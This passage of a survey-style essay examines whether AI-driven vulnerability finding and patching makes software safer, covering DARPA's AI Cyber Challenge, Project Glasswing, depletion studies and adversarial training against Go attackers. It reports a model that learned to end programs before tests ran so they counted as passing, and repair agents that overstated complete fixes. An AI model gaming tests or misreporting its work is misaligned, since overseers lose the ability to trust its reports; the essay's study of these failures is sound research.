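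*An Exploratory Study on Regression Vulnerabilities* (2022) reports that developers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, consider fuzzing very good at catching regressions. But two of them said that Mozilla's fuzzers run periodically, not for every bug fix. Fixing one regression can also introduce another, and *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, describes sequences of regressions that arose this way.

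All these counts date from 2022 or earlier, when people wrote nearly all patches. As a rough baseline, one security fix in ten had a problem that somebody later had to correct, as did perhaps one in five fixes for operating-system bugs in general.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

Early automated repair tools succeeded much less often. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites an earlier evaluation in which the best tools of the time produced a testable patch for about 20% of real vulnerabilities. About 44% of those patches fixed the flaw without breaking the program, so the tools fully repaired fewer than one vulnerability in ten.

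The final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2025, is the largest public test of systems that find and patch software flaws automatically. Experts wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelled them on historical vulnerabilities, and planted them in real open-source programs. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists' systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43.

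Those 43 patched flaws are 68% of the flaws planted and 80% of those the systems found. DARPA's announcement at one point wrongly gives 68% as the share of identified vulnerabilities. DARPA also first put the number of planted flaws at 70, so some reports give different percentages. Cybersecurity Dive used that total and reported that the teams had found 77% and patched 61%. It also mentions four hours of computing for each team, whereas *SoK*, which draws on the organisers' own records, describes about 143 hours of autonomous operation.

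At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% found and 25% patched. If both are shares of the planted flaws, the systems patched about 68% of the flaws they found, compared with about 80% at the final. Most of the progress between the two events would then have come from finding more flaws.

The 43 is also a pooled total, which counts a flaw as patched if any of the seven systems patched it. The winning system alone made fewer repairs. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its system, reports that the system found 43 planted flaws (the same number by coincidence) and produced plausible patches for 42, but only 31 of the patches were correct.

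*PatchIsland* (2026) defines a plausible patch as one that stops the known exploit and passes the program's functional tests. The contest organisers also tried each patch against every team's exploits and inspected the patches by hand after the contest. About a quarter of the winner's plausible patches were therefore not accepted as correct. The organisers did not publish their detailed findings, so the team could not work out which patches had earned points. Any system that tests its own repairs only by replaying the exploit and running the usual tests could accept incorrect patches in the same way.

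The winner had eight different patching agents, and the best of them alone produced plausible patches for 29 flaws. Running several agents therefore added many patches, though nobody has published how many of the added patches were correct.

Some other teams submitted far more bad patches. Patch accuracy, the share of a team's submitted patches that the organisers accepted, was above 75% for most teams but 31.7% for Theori and 23.3% for the team behind FuzzingBrain. *SoK* attributes the low figures mainly to bursts of invalid submissions on a few programs. Teams also lost points for duplicate patches, so low accuracy may not always mean the repairs were faulty.

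The scoring penalized such errors only lightly. A team that was right half the time on a given program lost only 6% of its points there, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. Even so, Theori would have finished second without the penalty. Light penalties make sense in a contest meant to encourage ambitious systems, but they reward a strategy that would be dangerous in a system that installs its own patches. If that system were right only half the time, half the patches it was already running would be wrong.

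Every finalist's system rebuilt the program after a repair and checked that the exploit no longer worked, and all but one ran the project's own tests. Only two also briefly fuzzed the patched program to look for an incomplete fix. These checks leave much of the new version's attack surface untested.

The teams also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11 of them. DARPA's announcement does not include the number of these patches that the projects' maintainers accepted.

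### New flaws in patches written by AI

The contest measured whether a patch removed a known flaw. Finding out whether the patch added a new one is harder, because there is no exploit to replay.

*How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) compared fixes written by AI models with those written by developers, using real problem reports from open-source projects in the SWE-bench collection. The researchers searched both sets of fixes for new vulnerabilities and confirmed them by hand. Llama 3.3, a Meta model from 2024, introduced 135 vulnerabilities, while the developers introduced 12. In one case, the model was asked to improve how a program scrambles stored passwords. The program already used Argon2, which is designed to slow down guessing. Instead of upgrading it, the model wrote a new routine around SHA-256, a fast general-purpose function poorly suited to passwords.

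The rates behind the 11 to 1 ratio are low. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of people who patch software with AI assistance, says the comparison covered more than 20,000 problem reports. Llama 3.3 therefore added fewer than seven confirmed vulnerabilities per 1,000 reports, and the developers added fewer than one. If those were all the new flaws, $q$ would be under 0.01 and would hardly affect the steady number of flaws. But there were surely others, since the researchers could confirm only the flaws their search found.

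The result also depends on the model. GPT-5.4 nano, a small but much newer OpenAI model, added three vulnerabilities on SWE-bench's test set, where the developers had added two. These counts are too small to show whether the model or the developers add more flaws, but they don't support the idea that every AI model adds flaws at ten times the human rate.

Most SWE-bench reports concern ordinary bugs, so these rates may not apply to security repairs. Ordinary tests are also unlikely to detect a vulnerability that a repair adds. They often fail even to show whether a patch fixes the original bug. *Helpful or Harmful?* cites an analysis called SWE-Bench+, which reported that 31% of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests did so only because the tests were weak.

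*Helpful or Harmful?* also describes work by Baker and colleagues in which a model learned during training to cheat on such tests. Its task was to make all of a program's tests pass, and it found that it could end the program before the tests ran, in a way that registered as success. The same could happen in a self-patching system that trains its repairer on test results, because the training rewards whatever makes the tests pass.

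### When the attacker can read the patch

The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge checked patches with exploits written for the original program. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (October 2026), Heldt, Turk and colleagues instead tested repairs against adaptive attackers.

The researchers mainly used five software environments, each with a target program, the set-up needed to run it and a set of tests. Four contain flaws they had investigated themselves, and the fifth is a variant of a protocol that they constructed. They had privately reported some of the flaws to the software's makers, who had not yet fixed them. No public source described the flaws or their repairs at the time of the tests, so a model was much less likely to succeed by recalling a published answer.

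In one experiment, seven AI systems attacked and repaired the programs as separate tasks, with three hours for each. The researchers' grading programs scored the work from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and a repair also had to keep the program working. In another experiment, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, an attacking agent and a defending agent took turns on the same program. The agents saw each other's exploits and patches, and every change stayed in place for the next round. This second experiment is the closest of these studies to a self-patching system because AI repairs the same code repeatedly.

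The agents played 576 rounds in 84 separate histories. In 117 of these rounds, the defender moved first and changed the source code. The attacker won 115 of those 117. The table compares those rounds with the average scores from the separate tasks.

| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score | Rounds with a code change | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 | 49 | 47 |
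| B | 0.324 | 0.379 | 21 | 21 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 | 11 | 11 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 | 14 | 14 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 | 22 | 22 |

Attackers won 115 of 117 rounds, but some of those wins may not have involved getting around an AI-written patch. The defender won a round only if the program could still be built, still worked and resisted attack, so a patch that broke the program counted as a win for the attacker even if no exploit succeeded. Heldt and colleagues reviewed only five rounds in enough detail to establish what had happened to the patch. In one of them, a test confirmed that the original exploit no longer worked, the attacker read the patch, and a later test showed a successful attack. This case shows that attackers can bypass a patch in this way, but not how often they do.

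The rounds are also not independent. Both agents continued earlier sessions on code that included the results of earlier rounds, so a defender that had misunderstood the flaw could lose repeatedly for the same reason. The 117 rounds therefore amount to far fewer separate trials.

In environments C and D0, no system earned any credit for a repair even when there was no attacker to respond to it, so the 25 lost rounds there probably had more to do with the difficulty of the repair than the skill of the attacker. Environment A is more informative because repairs there did earn credit. They scored 0.5 on average as a separate task, and in a small experiment with the newer GPT-6 Sol, all three repairs that the researchers could match with an attack earned full marks. Yet the defender lost 47 of 49 rounds in that environment. This may well be because the attacker could read each patch, but the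 experiments also differed in their models and in what counted as success.

Another measurement avoids some of these problems. Heldt and colleagues looked for intervals in the defender's work when the software did not change, the original exploit failed and they had a result for at least one other exploit. Another exploit succeeded in 92 of the 524 intervals, or 17.6%. This measurement does not count a broken program as a win for the attacker. However, the intervals include half-finished work as well as submitted patches, and many come from the same sessions. Trying more exploits could have raised the figure but not lowered it.

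The 17.6% rate is more than twice Li and Paxson's estimate of how often people's fixes are incomplete, but the two figures are hardly comparable. Li and Paxson could count a hole only if someone later found and fixed it, whereas Heldt and colleagues already had other exploits to try. Testing human patches the same way would probably reveal a higher failure rate too.

### Easier flaws and false claims of success

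Heldt and colleagues obtained much better results on 209 memory-safety vulnerabilities that were already public. These are flaws that let a program read or write memory that it shouldn't. Three AI systems attempted both an attack and a repair for each:

- GPT-5.5 succeeded in 201 attacks and 178 repairs (85%).
- GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 161 attacks and 175 repairs (84%).
- Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 167 attacks and 120 repairs (57%).

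A repair passed if the patched program could be built and the visible signs of the exploit were gone. This is close to the standard for a plausible patch, so the share of complete repairs may be lower. The models may have seen the public fixes during training, which could explain the gap between these results and the poor scores in the five nonpublic environments. But the two sets also differ in difficulty, scoring and the systems that took part, so the study doesn't show whether this is the cause.

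All three systems did worse than their own average on use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed. Opus 4.7 exploited all 20 but repaired only 11. These flaws come from events happening in the wrong order, as do many of the concurrency bugs that people found hardest to fix in 2011. Twenty cases are too few to establish a pattern, but it is reasonable to expect both people and machines to repair such flaws incompletely.

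Some failures in the nonpublic environments happened because the agents didn't know where to look. When the researchers told them where in the source code to search, average repair scores rose by 0.11 to 0.19 in three of the five environments and stayed the same in the other two.

Asking the agent to review its own work helped less. In the experiment with GPT-6 Sol, every repairing agent was told to continue and review its patch, either in general terms or with a structured procedure. The two kinds of review led to the same score in eight of nine matched pairs, and in six of those the score was zero. In the ninth pair, the structured review scored 0.833 and the general one scored zero. Because every agent was told to review, the experiment doesn't measure how much reviewing itself helps.

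The agents were also poor judges of whether they had finished. Heldt and colleagues compared the agents' claims with their scores in a sample of 65 execution records. In the nonpublic environments, agents claimed a complete repair in 12 records with a known score, and nine of those repairs fell short of full credit. On a separate set of cryptographic tasks, one in five such repairs fell short. One agent reported that its own tests had passed, but its patch had stopped the security failures by breaking something that used to work, and it scored zero. Heldt and colleagues describe such claims as overstatement and say that they do not establish an intention to deceive.

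These 12 records are a small sample from difficult tasks, and the proportion could be quite different on ordinary software. But in a self-patching system, the agent's own verdict may be the only check before a patch is released. A system that released every repair its agent declared complete would have released nine of these 12 with part of the work missing.

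## Can a program run out of vulnerabilities?

The repairs described so far all began with a flaw that somebody had found, but a program may contain many others. Repair makes it safer in the long run only if each correct fix leaves noticeably fewer flaws for the next attacker. A program that never changes has a finite number of lines, so it has a finite number of flaws. But if it has thousands and people fix ten a year, it will go out of use long before the flaws run out.

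### The dispute over depletion

In the mid-2000s, Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for signs of depletion in ICAT, a US government index that later became the National Vulnerability Database. If flaws were running out, he reasoned, people should report fewer of them as a program aged. The simplest model assumes that every remaining flaw is equally likely to come to light next. If a program starts with $N$ flaws and searchers find each one at rate $b$, the expected rate of reports after time $t$ is

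$$N b e^{-bt}.$$

Rescorla tested whether the rate of finding flaws fell over time in four programs (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0), each with between 39 and 111 known flaws. None showed a statistically significant decline, whether he fitted a straight line or an exponential curve. He then grouped 1,391 flaws by the year they entered the code, using the earliest affected version to date each one. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

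When Rescorla pooled all the flaws, reports fell as the flaws aged. The fitted curve implies that half of the flaws are found within about 2.8 years, though he gives 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another. He thought even this result overstated depletion, because a program released near the end of his data could not yet have any old flaws to report.

Rescorla could easily have missed a real decline with this data. The fitted line sloped downwards for three of the four programs and all four yearly groups, but the margins of error were wide. He claimed only that he could not rule out a constant rate.

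The answer mattered to him because publishing a flaw along with its fix also tells attackers about it. Let $p_r$ be the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw independently, $C_{priv}$ the harm done while only attackers know of it, and $C_{pub}$ the harm done after publication. Publishing reduces the expected harm only if

$$p_r\,(C_{priv} + C_{pub}) > C_{pub}.$$

If a program has a nearly unlimited number of flaws, two people will rarely find the same one, so $p_r$ is close to zero and publishing a flaw does more harm than good. Rescorla noted that the calculation changes if the owner can fix a flaw without revealing it, and that wider use of automatic patching would reduce $C_{pub}$.

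Ozment and Schechter answered him in 2006, in *Milk or Wine*, with better data on a single operating system, OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority. For each flaw discovered between May 1998 and November 2005, the researchers checked old versions of the source code to find when it was introduced. Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already in the version with which the study began, and they call these "foundational".

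Reports of foundational flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. In the model the researchers fitted, the expected wait for the next report grew from about 20 days to about 42 days. The model also estimated that 67.6% of foundational flaws had been found, which would leave about 42 undiscovered. That estimate is fragile, because only one of the seven models they tried fitted the data acceptably. The decline doesn't depend on the choice of model, and a separate statistical test confirmed it.

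Even so, depletion was slow. The median foundational flaw in their data took 2.6 years from the start of the study to be found, and the true median must be longer because some flaws had not yet been found. The result also changed as the data improved. Ozment had analysed a smaller set of OpenBSD flaws in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, and he later added a note that depletion started later and ran more slowly than he had first calculated.

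### Fewer flaws or less searching?

The number of reports in a month depends on three things:

$$\text{reports} \approx E \times p \times S,$$

where $E$ is the effort that people put into searching, $p$ is the chance that one unit of effort finds a particular flaw, and $S$ is the number of flaws left. OpenBSD's reports could have halved because half of the flaws were gone. They could also have halved because people spent half as much time looking. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge this problem, since vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched, for how long or how skilfully.

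Rescorla had the same difficulty in reverse. If more people started searching as a program became popular, their extra finds could have hidden a real decline in the number of flaws. He could measure effort only by the number of flaws found, which was what he was trying to explain.

Later work suggests that the number of flaws fixed depends heavily on effort. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Apache Tomcat. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them. The extra people may have led to more fixes, or a rise in flaws may have drawn in more people. Either way, the number of fixes is a poor guide to how many flaws remain.

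The decline in OpenBSD has lasted. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the record to 2020, added nine years of data on Mozilla's Firefox browser, and concluded that both had become less vulnerable. Chance is unlikely to explain a decline over 22 years, but interest in a program can also fade over decades, which could reduce the number of vulnerabilities people find.

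A falling discovery rate can mislead even when search effort stays constant, because some flaws are much harder to find than others. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws, each with a 10% chance per month of being found and fixed, and 100 hard ones, each with a 0.1% chance. In the first month, searchers find about ten. Three years later, they find about one every three months, a fall of 97%, and the program seems to have few flaws left. But about 99 of the original 200 remain, nearly all of them hard. If a new tool then makes the hard flaws as easy to find as the easy ones were, searchers will again find about ten a month, even though nobody has added new flaws.

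### What the next flaw costs

Effort is much easier to measure in fuzzing, where it is the number of inputs the fuzzer tries. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied what more effort achieves by running two widely used fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time.

Böhme and Falk estimated the effect of adding machines by rescaling the times in their existing records, which didn't require a larger budget. They assumed perfect coordination, so that if a fuzzer on one machine reaches a flaw after eight minutes, eight machines would reach it after one. Real machines lose some time to coordination, so their estimates of how many machines are needed are, if anything, too low.

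Doubling the number of machines let a fuzzer find the same flaws in half the time, but finding more flaws in the same time required multiplying the number of machines for each additional flaw. In tests on 25 programs with one known vulnerability each, every doubling of the number of machines increased the number of vulnerabilities found by a nearly constant amount. Because these vulnerabilities were already known, the experiment shows how the number of machines needed grows for findable flaws but gives little evidence about flaws that fuzzing can't reach.

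The pattern makes sense if flaws differ widely in how many inputs trigger them. Suppose one input in a thousand triggers the first flaw, one in ten thousand the second, one in a hundred thousand the third, and so on. Each new flaw then takes about ten times as many inputs to find as the last.

Böhme and Falk imagine that Google's fuzzers, running on 25,000 machines, have stopped finding anything new. Google then uses 100 times as many machines for a month and finds five critical flaws, which it fixes. An attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines, another hundredfold increase, to find at most five more in a month. At that rate, each further flaw takes about 2.5 times as many machines as the one before.

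This helps a self-patching system whose attackers use the same methods as its own tester. Once the tester has found nothing for a month, an attacker needs vastly more computing power than the tester to get much further. But flaws the tester has already found take little computing power to find again, so attackers with far fewer machines can reach them if repair is slow.

The law assumes that the fuzzer stays the same. A different method may find in minutes a flaw that a fuzzer would need centuries to trigger. A lack of new findings therefore depends on the search method as well as the program, and means that any remaining flaws are too rare or too strange for that method to find within its budget.

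### Firefox, curl and OpenBSD in 2026

A much stronger tool for finding vulnerabilities appeared on 7 April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing. The project gave selected organisations access to Anthropic's unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. The company reported that the model had already found serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser.

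One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. It had gone unreported through nearly all of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, and for two decades afterwards. This doesn't contradict their paper, whose model estimated that about a third of the foundational flaws were still undiscovered in 2005.

Firefox offers better data. According to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026), Mozilla fixed an average of 21.5 vulnerabilities a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Mythos Preview found 271 of the 423, and Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity. Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* lists a 15-year-old flaw and a 20-year-old flaw among the finds. The monthly count rose because $p$ in the formula above jumped and $E$ probably rose too, not because Firefox had suddenly become 20 times worse.

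Two months earlier, in February 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had searched the same browser. Anthropic reports that it found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of them of high severity. If Mozilla had rerun that model until it found nothing more, Mozilla might have concluded that Firefox had no vulnerabilities left while many of the 271 vulnerabilities were still in the code.

Besides the change of model, Mozilla's engineers had become much better at steering the models and filtering their output, according to a Mozilla explanation that the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. A test report that names only the model therefore leaves out part of how the search was done.

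Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, shows the opposite mistake. In May 2026 its lead developer reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) that Mythos Preview had found exactly one vulnerability. The model had made five claims, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

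Curl still had many vulnerabilities when it would have been natural to conclude that it had almost none. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a later community effort led to fixes for 18 vulnerabilities, the most in any single curl release, including one that had been in the code for 25 years.

None of the 18 was rated above medium severity, and 14 were low. Stenberg later described another AI scan in which 41 of 45 findings were real problems, but so trivial that he was reconsidering whether to keep taking part. People and machines keep finding flaws in curl, but the flaws seem to matter less, which is probably the best sign of depletion in the 2026 records. It is still weak evidence, because the searches used different methods and a more capable tool might find something serious.

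Running the same model again on the repaired program, with the same instructions and budget, would provide stronger evidence. If it found 271 flaws the first time and 20 the second, that would show that the flaws it could find under those conditions were running out. None of the counts given here for Firefox or curl comes from such a repeat.

### Project Glasswing's backlog

Fixing a flaw reduces the number left in a program, but in Project Glasswing fixing has fallen far behind finding. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, covers a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be as severe as claimed.

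Anthropic estimated that it had told maintainers about 530 high or critical flaws, of which they had patched 75 (14%). The table gives the figures for all severities. The May figures for disclosure and patching come from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Garrity collected the later ones when the project was nearly five months old.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | Nearly five months after launch |
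|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,550 |
| Patched | 97 | 202 or 421 |

The last row has two figures because Anthropic listed 202 fixed findings in its public ledger but claimed 421 on its dashboard. Even the higher figure is only 1.6% of the candidates.

Anthropic attributes the low total in May partly to timing, since the industry's convention gives maintainers 90 days, and partly to silent fixes it may have missed. It also concedes that maintainers are overloaded. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked the company to report more slowly. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, finds something "fishy" in the data and objects that the company asks for trust instead of releasing details.

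Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, found reasons for caution in the later data. Among the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The ledger also contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202). The project's totals are therefore not a reliable count of dangerous flaws, though there is little doubt that the model found many real ones.

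The number of candidates grew by only 14% between the two dates, after more than 23,000 had accumulated by May. This could be a sign of depletion, but it could equally reflect a change in effort. In a later update, Anthropic wrote that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them, and a company with thousands of unchecked findings has little reason to look for more. Ozment and Schechter faced the same ambiguity with OpenBSD.

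Garrity's data is also relevant to $p_r$, Rescorla's probability that someone else will rediscover a flaw. In 18 cases, somebody had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Some of these fixes may have been accidental, but Garrity also notes cases where several researchers reported the same AI-discovered flaw. If many searchers use similar models, they are likely to find similar flaws. That would raise $p_r$ and make the case for publishing fixes stronger than in the world Rescorla described.

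According to Anthropic's May update, the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company and a partner in the project, contained more than five times as many patches as usual. This is a vendor's figure, and a large batch of patches could mean either that the stock of vulnerabilities is shrinking or that it is very large.

### Can AI find them all?

Mozilla makes the most prominent case that a program can run out of vulnerabilities. In *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, argues that attackers used to benefit because human experts could find flaws that automated tools missed. An attacker could spend months of expert work on one such flaw, while the defender had to find them all. If a model can find everything that an expert can, and cheaply, the attacker loses that advantage. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found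 by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Holley as saying that the flaws are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all".

Mozilla supports this by observing that Mythos Preview found no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and that no type of flaw known to humans seemed beyond the model. If there were flaws that only machines could find, one might expect a model this capable to have found a few. But a model that can find flaws of every known type may still miss particular ones, as the curl results suggest. It is also easier to judge that a person could have found a flaw once somebody has pointed it out.

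The security company AISLE agrees that software has a finite number of flaws but thinks they are nowhere near exhausted. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that each improvement in AI makes it possible to find a further set of difficult flaws. It cites OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, where a decade of continuous automated testing has kept finding flaws. AISLE has a commercial interest in flaw-finding remaining valuable, but its argument fits the Firefox record, where each stronger model found more flaws than the last.

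In *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs* (October 2026), Joshua Saxe objects that some flaws are not visible in the code. He separates flaws in any program, such as memory corruption, from behaviour that is a flaw only because it isn't what the owner wants. In his example, only doctors with US citizenship may read a medical database, but the program also lets in nurse practitioners who are citizens. The rule isn't written anywhere in the program, so a model cannot identify the flaw even by reading every line. Somebody has to give it the rule, which the organisation may first have to decide.

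Saxe argues that a mathematical proof that the code is correct doesn't solve this problem, because a proof covers only the properties somebody specified, under stated assumptions. Suppose a program runs files it downloads from trusted websites, and a proof guarantees that it won't leak secrets as long as those files are safe. If an attacker takes over one of the websites, its files may no longer be safe. The proof is still valid, but its assumption no longer holds, so the program may leak secrets.

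Saxe adds that modern programs are often parts of larger systems that belong to several organisations, which don't share their code with one another. A flaw can arise from how two programs interact even if each works as its developers intended. Nobody can examine the whole system, so any proof about it has to simplify the parts its authors cannot see.

Holley and Saxe disagree less than their headlines suggest. Saxe accepts that cheap and capable AI could find and fix memory corruption with little human help, and he thinks defenders can make the remaining flaws expensive to find. Holley is writing about a browser, where much of the specification is obvious, such as the rule that a web page must not take control of the computer. In that kind of program, it is plausible that nearly all the flaws that break such rules could be found and fixed. This is much less plausible for a hospital's database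 or a company's payment system, where the rules are specific to the organisation, partly unwritten and likely to change.

Saxe also denies that anyone can know when the search is complete, and on this point the evidence supports him against the optimists. Firefox, curl and OpenBSD all contained flaws at least 20 years old, despite years of expert review. Defenders might find the last flaw in a program without knowing that it was the last.

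### Old code and new code

Code can run out of vulnerabilities only if it stays the same. In OpenBSD, versions released after the study began introduced 53 of the 140 flaws. Ozment and Schechter compared eight versions by the number of flaws reported within four years of release. The original code had 5.8 flaws per million lines, while the code added in later versions had between 0 and 21.4, with no steady improvement. Shi and colleagues, who had a longer record, also found that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code.

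The version with the highest rate introduced OpenSSL and a program for exchanging encryption keys, which together account for five of its 14 flaws. Ozment and Schechter suggest that security features may attract more scrutiny or be more likely to contain vulnerabilities.

Clearing out old flaws, as Mozilla did in April 2026, lowers the number of open flaws, but by the earlier formula the number will gradually return to its steady level unless new flaws arrive more slowly or repairs speed up. Flaws that developers catch before release don't count as arrivals, so the lasting benefit of a better searcher may come from using it on each change before release. Anthropic expects its models to be used this way eventually.

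Old code can also gain vulnerabilities without being edited. When researchers discover a new kind of attack, code that everyone had considered harmless can become vulnerable. Developers also copy unchanged files into other parts of a system, where the same code may receive input it wasn't written to handle. Ozment and Schechter noticed that such copying sometimes increased the amount of original code in OpenBSD from one version to the next.

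Some design changes make flaws useless without anyone having to find them. Researchers had repeatedly escaped from Firefox's sandbox, which confines the code of a web page, by altering shared templates called prototypes in a more privileged part of the browser. Mozilla's developers locked these templates by default instead of repairing each case. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the logs of the AI search contain many attempts at this kind of escape, all of which the change had blocked. A count of vulnerabilities does not measure such progress. OpenBSD's developers had likewise made many flaws less harmful by randomising how the system allocates memory, and Ozment and Schechter warn that their figures probably understate the improvement for this reason.

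## Does training an AI model against its own attackers make it robust?

When developers repair an AI model by training it further, part of the new training material can consist of attacks. This is called adversarial training, and a typical round has four steps:

1. Freeze the current model, the defender, so that it stops changing.
2. Have an attacker, often another AI model, search for attacks that work against it.
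3. Train the defender on those attacks mixed with ordinary tasks, rewarding it for resisting the attacks and for still doing the tasks well.
4. Freeze the new defender and start again.

In self-play, the attacker and the defender learn at the same time instead of taking turns. One side's success counts as the other's failure, and both may be copies of the same model.

Such a contest can steadily improve the defender, but it can also lead it to relearn the same defences repeatedly. Suppose there are only two attacks, A and B, and the defender has learnt to stop A. The attacker switches to B. If training against B leaves the protection against A intact, the defender now stops both. But training can overwrite what a model learnt earlier, especially if the new material contains no examples of A. The defender then forgets how to stop A, the attacker returns to it, and the cycle repeats. The defender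 beats the latest attacker after every round, so a developer who tests only against that attacker will not notice the cycle.

A common remedy is to keep training against old opponents. The poker program in *AlphaExploitem* (2026), for example, plays against earlier versions of itself and some deliberately weak players that its developers wrote by hand.

### Where the contest could come to rest

Game theorists call a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium if neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. An equilibrium is not necessarily safe. If the defender in the example can guard against only one attack at a time, then at equilibrium both sides choose between A and B at random, and half of the attacks succeed.

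Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, prove a better result for language models, which always have a safe move available because they can refuse. In their game, a judge scores each answer as −1 if it is unsafe and as 0 or more if it is safe. A refusal scores 0. The defender wants a high score and the attacker a low one. The proof is by contradiction:

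1. Suppose that, at equilibrium, the defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt.
2. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the score at −1, the lowest possible. At equilibrium the attacker already does at least this well, so the score must be −1.
3. The defender could then raise the score to 0 by refusing everything. But at equilibrium it can't do better by changing its strategy, so the supposition was false.

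At equilibrium, then, the judge rates every answer as safe. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the proof doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium.

A defender that refuses everything would also satisfy the theorem. They exclude it by requiring the defender to answer harmless requests. Their claim that the guarantee still carries over word for word isn't quite right, because the third step relies on the defender that refuses everything, which the new requirement forbids. The step would still work if some permitted defender refused every harmful request and answered every harmless one safely. Whether such a defender exists depends on the policy, as it did for the perfect guards that Amer and colleagues studied.

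### Nine rounds against a Go program

The clearest early test of repeated adversarial training comes from Go, a board game in which players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The amount of search is measured in visits, and KataGo plays better than any human with about 64 or more visits per move.

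In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained an attacker that beat KataGo but lost to human amateurs. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then captures the ring when KataGo fails to protect it. The attacker won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo that used 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this weakness through training. They chose Go because it should be an easy case. The attacker can make only legal moves, and the defender doesn't have to give up ordinary playing strength to become robust. The program is also far stronger than any human, and even a human novice can learn to avoid the ring attack.

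The training ran for nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, the defender trained until its results stopped improving, playing 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Then a new attacker trained against the improved defender. The attackers could run the defender's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

The process met the condition of retention fairly well. Each defender quickly reached a win rate above 95% at 256 visits against the attacker it trained on, and with at least 16 visits it typically beat all the earlier attackers too. Tseng and colleagues attribute this retention to the large store of past games used in training, which still contained games from every earlier round. However, the defenders rarely reached a 100% win rate, even against these weak and peculiar opponents.

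New attackers still beat the final defender. Tseng and colleagues trained one that had never played against the intermediate defenders, starting from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned the ring attack. It found a form of the ring attack by itself and won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender. More search helped the defender greatly against this attacker, which won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. But the ninth attacker in the original series, trained with 26% of the computing used for the defender, won 42% even at 65,536 visits.

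All the attackers in the series used rings, which varied in size, position and the stones inside them. A human would find these differences slight, but the defender had learnt to handle particular rings without learning the general idea. Each repair therefore covered far fewer ring attacks than a human's understanding would have.

The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did rather badly against the defenders they trained on, but this didn't mean the defence was nearly complete. The ninth attacker, which trained for longer, beat all the earlier defenders too, even when those defenders used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues think the three weak attackers had got stuck during training.

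Nine rounds of training made some attacks require more computation. Once the original attacker could beat KataGo at low search, it quickly learnt to beat it at high search, while the new attacker stalled. At 256 visits, the training brought no such gain. The new attacker passed a 60% win rate there after about 500 days of computation on a single graphics processor, sooner than the original attacker had learnt to beat the undefended program.

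### Other repairs to KataGo

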